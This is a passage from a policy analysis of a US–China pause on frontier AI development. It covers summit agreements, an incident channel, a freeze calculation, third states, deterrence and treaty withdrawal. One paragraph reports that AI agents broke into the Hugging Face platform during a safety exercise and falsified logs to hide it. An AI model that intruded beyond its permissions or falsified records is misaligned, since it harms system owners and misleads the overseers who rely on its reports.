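China has similar grounds to doubt the United States, which walked out of the talks on biological inspections and later left the ABM and INF treaties. The United States has tended to leave openly, which is less dangerous than cheating because the other side knows. But it could leave a pause with more chips than any other country and resume development at once. Under voluntary rules, the US government might also fail to notice a breach by one of its own companies. Distrust is therefore a reason to want inspections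 of both countries, not only China.

### Washington as the holdout

On 26 September, as Xi's visit ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that other people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot, and that a leader doesn't "open it up". Inspectors cannot verify a pause without seeing some of what each side is doing, so a president unwilling to open anything up would reject inspections even if he accepted a pause.

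His later remarks are harder to reconcile. Speaking at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence might turn out to be "too super", but he gave no details. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI of every kind, short for "super intelligence" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

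These remarks may mean that Trump objects to global rules and to losing the lead, but not to an arrangement between two leaders. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its advantage. The two governments disagree about how many countries should take part. Trump described the guardrails as a matter for "the two of us", while Xi wants a leading role for the United Nations, where every state would have a voice.

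Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's work shows how closely American policy ties AI talks with China to limits on its access to chips. He leads the talks. His department also helped write the November rule against renting American chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Commerce Department issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been more willing to sell chips to China, so the American position could change if the balance of influence within the cabinet shifted.

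### Americans who want to slow down

Some of the people building frontier systems disagree with the president. In September Amodei published an essay calling for developers to pace the frontier, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly backed him. Amodei proposes that an outside evaluator work inside each laboratory with an employee's access, including continuing access to training. Chinese rules have no equivalent. He also proposes checkpoints that would take effect when a model showed particular dangerous capabilities. His later essay sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

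The proposal is a slowdown with inspectors, and would become a pause only if a model failed a checkpoint and development stopped. It is still relevant to a pause because evaluators who could tell whether a laboratory had crossed a threshold could also tell whether it had stopped. Amodei and Altman say that their companies have already slowed some internal work, and Altman says that this was a real competitive disadvantage. Their example shows that a company can slow down without waiting for China, but it is weaker evidence that a government would, since a company can resume whenever it likes.

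Amodei combines pacing with measures to keep the United States ahead. He wants to block chip sales to China, prevent the theft of model weights and restrict distillation (training one model on another's outputs). From an American point of view, these measures make slowing down safer. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a package as well as its safety benefits.

Others go further. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, and called on researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, in which voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data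 centres. Trump's position may therefore not last, although the elections did not show that voters want a pause. He has two years left in office, and a long pause would also need his successors' support.

### What the summits produced

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first AI talks on the weekend before Xi's September visit, as part of a round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The summit produced two agreements on AI, which each government announced in its own words.

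| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical and do not mention any limits. The dialogue is about AI in general, although its American name refers to "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

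On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn). Bessent said in a November speech that the United States expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, then reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November.

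It is unclear whether that meeting took place. In early December the South China Morning Post could not establish the status of either the dialogue or the incident channel, and said Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit. The November round had produced no agreed text, definition of an incident or list of contacts.

The Shenzhen summit produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government put this in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no military limits. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on any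 use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation, but the governments have not said what counts as a major action or how either would check on the other (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Sceptics and optimists

Chris McGuire, who used to work on the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence. VOA, which reported his comments, also quoted several analysts who are more hopeful about small steps.

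According to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, with technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. This happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

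Gong made a similar proposal from the Chinese side, suggesting that the two countries agree on what an AI accident is and then decide which ones governments must report. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees a conversation about risks as the realistic short-term goal. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Both governments could build on existing measures, since China requires some checks before launch and the United States has its voluntary access scheme.

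An incident channel could become part of a verified pause, because a government that had learned to collect accident reports from its companies would be better able to collect reports on their training runs. But the channel would carry only what each side chose to send, so it could not replace inspectors, who look for what a government leaves out. The talks also depend on good relations in other areas. Bessent and He began them during trade consultations, and the trade truce expires in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before that deadline. China has already called off nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could call off these talks over chips.

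### Who gains from a freeze

A freeze would preserve the leader's advantage and spare the follower a race it might lose. Each government has publicly emphasised what the other would gain. Trump says others want to stop the United States because it is ahead, while China objects to American proposals that would also keep China behind.

A simple calculation shows when each would accept. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a government, losing it is worth 0.2, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. Let *w* be the chance that the government thinks it has of winning, *p* the chance that it thinks a race would end in disaster, and *f* the value of a freeze that both sides keep. Racing is worth (1 − *p*)(*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)), so the government prefers a freeze if

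*p* > 1 − *f*/(*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)).

In the table, the United States always gives itself an 80% chance of winning.

| China's estimate of its own chance of winning | Value of a freeze to the US and China | US prefers a freeze if *p* is above | China prefers a freeze if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 and 0.5 | 29% | 0% (always prefers it) |
| 50% | 0.6 and 0.5 | 29% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 17% | 17% |
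| 50% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 17% | 50% |

The United States is the holdout if China expects to lose the race and a freeze would leave China in a tolerable position. China is the holdout if it thinks it has an even chance of winning and a freeze would leave it far behind. Whether China is decisive, as is commonly believed, therefore depends on the terms of the deal and on what Beijing believes about the race. Adding strict chip controls to a pause, as Amodei does with pacing, would move the two countries from the upper rows towards the lower ones, making a freeze easier to accept in Washington and harder in Beijing.

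The two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning can also add up to more than 100%. In the second and fourth rows, the United States thinks it has an 80% chance and China thinks it has a 50% chance. At least one of them is overestimating its chances, which makes a freeze look worse to it than it is. McGuire's remark that China is close enough to believe it can catch up describes this problem.

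In this calculation, a greater fear of defeat makes both countries more willing to freeze, provided that both sides keep the freeze. If losing were worth nothing instead of 0.2, the American threshold in the second row would fall from 29% to 25%, and China would prefer a freeze at any risk of disaster, however small. People usually cite fear of a rival's victory as a reason to race, and it does push a government back towards racing if that government doubts the other will comply. This is why verification matters so much to both.

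The numbers are invented, and a real government would not reduce the choice to one sum, but they illustrate how much the choice depends on *p*. A president who considers AI almost completely good presumably puts the risk of disaster far below 17%, so the United States would keep racing in every row. Gong, who describes AI as a human-built engineering system and not an uncontrollable force, probably would too. If a serious accident persuaded both governments that the risk was above 30%, both would prefer a freeze in the first three rows, and China would still refuse only in the last. An incident channel could help then by giving Washington and Beijing the same facts about what had gone wrong.

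## States outside a US–China agreement

If the United States and China signed a pause, a third state could still undo it by staying out and reaching the frontier. Each likely candidate lacks something it would need. The Gulf states have chips but few researchers, and India and Russia have the opposite problem. France has a developer, Mistral, but far less computing power than the United States or China.

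### The Gulf states and American export policy

American export policy largely determines how many states hold advanced chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without a licence, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries, including India and the Gulf states, fell in between.

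According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each country in this middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the national limit, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

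The rule would have made it hard for these countries to reach the frontier, but it would not have kept them below the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. At half their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could do the computation usually estimated for GPT-4's training in about nine days. They would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in eleven hours.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before it would have taken effect. That month it also announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large data centres. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes the agreements as pairing Gulf money with American technology, and CNAS sees a shift from restricting exports to promoting them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in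 Saudi Arabia. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each approval alone exceeded the ordinary limit the rule would have set for a whole country. The department later drafted another rule that would have reviewed sales according to computing power, but it never took effect, according to Fudan University in Shanghai.

The Gulf's stock of chips could grow quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the Emirates as the best places to build AI data centres, with India, Finland and Canada close behind. The ranking depends mainly on speed. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and a war that slowed construction in the Emirates by a year and a half would drop them to fourth.

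A coalition led by the United States and China would have strong leverage over the Gulf states, which import all their advanced chips and depend on American military protection. But chips already delivered would keep working for years, and companies could move there to escape a pause at home. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, warns in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that American companies could relocate development to countries such as the Emirates. MIRI's draft would require members to bar their companies and citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world.

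### France, India and Russia

France would be harder to cut off. Goods move freely within the European Union, so a ban on chip sales to France would be difficult to enforce without restricting sales to the other 26 members, including the Netherlands, whose cooperation the coalition needs because of ASML. France also has a history of refusing to depend on the superpowers for its security, and in February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment. But France is an American ally, and it would need many more imported chips to reach the frontier.

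India was among the countries that complained about their place in the diffusion rule. It has long objected to treaties that give a few states privileges, so it would probably resent a pause run by the US and China. Its workforce and domestic market also make a long-term chip programme worth trying, though for now it depends on imported chips.

Russia has skilled programmers and mathematicians but cannot legally buy American chips or make advanced ones itself. China is its most likely source of a large supply, so a joint pause would hurt it more than American controls do. Russia could still host researchers who wanted to continue, or a secret project run by a member of the pause.

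The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", meaning capable countries other than the United States and China, could probably build frontier models in the next few years by pooling their computing power. Keeping up afterwards would probably take far more investment. The paper adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against trying, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. A pause would make catching up less difficult by stopping the leaders from advancing.

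### What the proposals offer outsiders

Proposals for a pause, and for controls that could support one, differ in which states have to agree first. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that make advanced chips. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the campaign groups ControlAI and Conjecture, starts with states other than the superpowers. MIRI's draft and Plan A start with the United States and China.

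| Proposal | Who must agree first | What outsiders could gain by joining | What outsiders face if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 2 states, plus 4 chipmaking states in practice | Supervised use of members' chips, technical help | No chips, sanctions, then sabotage or seizure |
| Plan A | 2 states, plus the same 4 in practice | Data centres, access to AI systems, a share of the wealth | No licensed chips |
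| Secure Chips Agreement | 5 chipmaking states, probably without China | The right to import advanced chips | No advanced chips until they comply |
| Shared control of compute | Every state with a large share of the chips | A vote on when to stop, use of shared chips | Exclusion from the shared chips |
| Middle powers first | Roughly 28 to 35 states | Trade with members | Export controls, embargoes, and force in extreme cases |

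MIRI worries about states outside its proposed coalition even if they never try to build superintelligence. Members could hide research in those states, researchers could move there, and companies there could undercut members' companies that pay to comply. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, which burdens small members. MIRI would have the founding states pay most of the early costs and would give new members supervised access to computing power for permitted uses. It considers it vital that states with very large numbers of chips join, which would include the Gulf states if their plans succeed.

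A state that refused to join would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban its AI services. If it still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project, and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states respond to forbidden weapons programmes. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions.

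**Plan A.** Outsiders get more from Plan A but have little say in it. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in exchange for benefits. Scott Alexander considers their participation a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI. That may be true at the start, but it becomes less true as Plan A succeeds. One of the plan's developers said, in reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that it creates conditions in which more companies in more countries have frontier AI.

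Plan A therefore increases the number of frontier-capable states on purpose and relies on inspections to make them comply. If it collapsed, more states would be ready to race than when it began. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that would rise to 73% within twenty. Its developers put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 3–15% according to Friedman, and at 5–20% according to Rodriguez and Cox.

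The critic also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Governments would ban a practice if a majority considered it unsafe, with votes weighted by "bargaining clout". If the United States and China each had 45% of the votes and everyone else together had 10%, any two of the three could form a majority, so the smallest bloc would have as much power to decide a dispute as either superpower. The critic doubts that Washington or Beijing would give others that tie-breaking vote. Without it, the two could deadlock whenever they disagreed.

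Belfield modelled his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each state regulated frontier AI properly, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that passed. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. The plan is for safer development rather than a pause, but a coalition could use the same controls to enforce a pause.

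Belfield warns that states denied chips would have more reason to smuggle or make them, that China could see the agreement as hostile, and that other states could resent a division between those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. He thinks the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could "chafe" at limits on their imports. On China, he answers that current American controls already give it no access, while his agreement would offer a way to earn it.

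Belfield's agreement would be weaker in a pause than in normal times. He argues that stockpiling chips does not help an outsider much, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. If a pause also stopped members from improving chips, an outsider's stockpile would lose value only as the chips wore out.

A third approach is to share control of compute so that many states have the power to stop development. Finke notes that some researchers imagine signatories holding keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any signatory could shut it down by withholding a key. An international body could also keep most frontier chips at a few sites and let a minority of members shut them down.

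Under consensus, each new council member is another government that can block a decision to tighten the rules. If one or a few members could order a shutdown, each new member would instead be another government that might insist on stopping. If every member is independently 50% likely to vote for a shutdown when one is needed, the chance of a shutdown is 75% when either of two members can order it and 95% when any three of ten can. If each member is only 20% likely to do so, the chances are 36% and 32%, so the larger group is no safer. Each additional member could also vote to shut down the others' computing for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute. The US and China would have the most to lose because they own most of the chips.

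ControlAI and Conjecture propose an agreement that would start with middle powers and take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. On rough current figures, India and the 27 members of the European Union would together just reach both thresholds. Without India, the EU might need Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and South Korea to join.

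Members would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. They would agree on penalties in advance, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation, and impose them together so that a superpower could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence against dangerous research. ControlAI and Conjecture hope that each superpower would eventually rather join than be the last one isolated.

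Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls this proposal an honest account of what such a coalition would require, but an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Any member could gain a lot from a separate deal with Washington. He expects governments that are rebuilding their armies and defending their own industries to refuse to use their influence on a global mission. States that control part of the chip supply chain do have influence, but he thinks using it would be economic suicide unless AI had already left them desperate. The proposal is therefore a poor substitute for the superpowers' consent, though the same states would matter a great deal to a pause the superpowers had already agreed to.

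### Sabotage as a deterrent

A coalition could also rely on the threat of attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument that great powers, fearing for their survival, would use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and power plants to stop a rival from building superintelligence. On this argument, no government would gain by racing if all of them expected such attacks.

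In MIRI's view, deterrence alone would fail because some governments and companies would believe that superintelligence offered unlimited power and would try to build it whatever the threat. MIRI therefore wants the coalition to make it impossible for them to succeed, with attacks as a last resort. That standard is very hard to meet. If the coalition had a 90% chance of stopping any one project, and five outsiders tried independently, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded.

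The threat of a strike is also least credible against the states that are hardest to deny chips. France, India and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a coalition would hesitate to bomb a data centre in any of them. The Gulf states have no nuclear weapons, but a strike there could destroy chips that belong to American companies. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but a government could repair the damage or move the work to other machines.

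Deterrence works better between states that can hurt each other. Plan A uses a version of it between the United States and China, each of which could destroy much of the other's computing power. Friedman objects that the plan, which would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, treats the host countries as convenient locations rather than governments with their own interests. He also fears that exposed data centres would tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

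### When an outsider makes a member leave

An outsider could also break a pause by prompting a member to withdraw. Finke considers how much notice a withdrawing state should have to give. He imagines a non-signatory, previously far behind, that buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. In that case, a signatory should be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

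Finke recommends a notice period for withdrawal of four months, the time that the fastest frontier data centre took to build. With a one-year period, a signatory that gave notice the day an outsider began building such a data centre would still be bound for eight months after it opened. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers compared.

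Finke's figure assumes that the signatories have no reliable way to predict or prevent the outsider's purchases, and that construction times stay about the same. A working chip register would invalidate the first assumption. If construction times fell to two months, the same reasoning would cut the notice period to two months.

A short notice period also makes it easier for a signatory to leave for selfish reasons. A limit on training does not stop anyone from building data centres, so a state could finish its preparations before giving notice, and the others would have only four months to respond. Under MIRI's proposal, a withdrawing state would have twelve months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced. These terms would protect the remaining members better, but governments that doubt the danger would be less willing to sign,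 and the terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China.

A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count as such a change.

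### Rule by two or talks among all

States left out of a deal have ways to resist it. Harithas (2025), writing about the middle group of countries under the American diffusion rule, called it "naive" to expect them to accept permanent subordination. He predicted that they would try to join the favoured group, move closer to China, or form their own bloc. If China were part of the pause, moving closer to it would no longer be a way out, so outsiders would have fewer options than under the American rule. They would also have more reason to form a bloc, since neither superpower would be offering them better terms. Friedman similarly argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU would bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees instead of simply complying.

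The case for starting with the United States and China is that talks among all states would take too long. Negotiators spent six years on the biological weapons protocol and failed. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but governments did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. During six years of talks, the leading states could reach the AI capabilities that the pause was meant to prevent.

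Whether a two-state or a universal agreement is safer depends on how long the pause must last. Suppose that a race carries a 10% risk of disaster each year. Two states could agree on a pause after one year, but resentful outsiders would keep the yearly risk at 3%. All states could agree after six years, which would reduce the yearly risk to 1%.

| | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
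| Two states agree after one year | 32% | 50% |
| All states agree after six years | 49% | 54% |
| Two agree after one year, and the rest join after six | 26% | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why most designs that begin with two states are meant to add others later. The gain disappears if the terms of the first deal make outsiders unwilling ever to join, so an early two-state deal is a good choice only if it gives other states an attractive way to join.

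The diffusion rule handled promotion badly, because it let a government negotiate for more chips but did not mention any way to move into the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 article urged the administration to make clear that promotion was possible. The founders of a pause could publish their terms from the start, such as what inspections a state must accept to receive chips, and how much computing power or control over the supply chain would earn it a seat on the council. India or France would probably still object to having had no part in writing those terms. Inviting them to the first talks would answer that objection, but it would also add governments that could delay the agreement.
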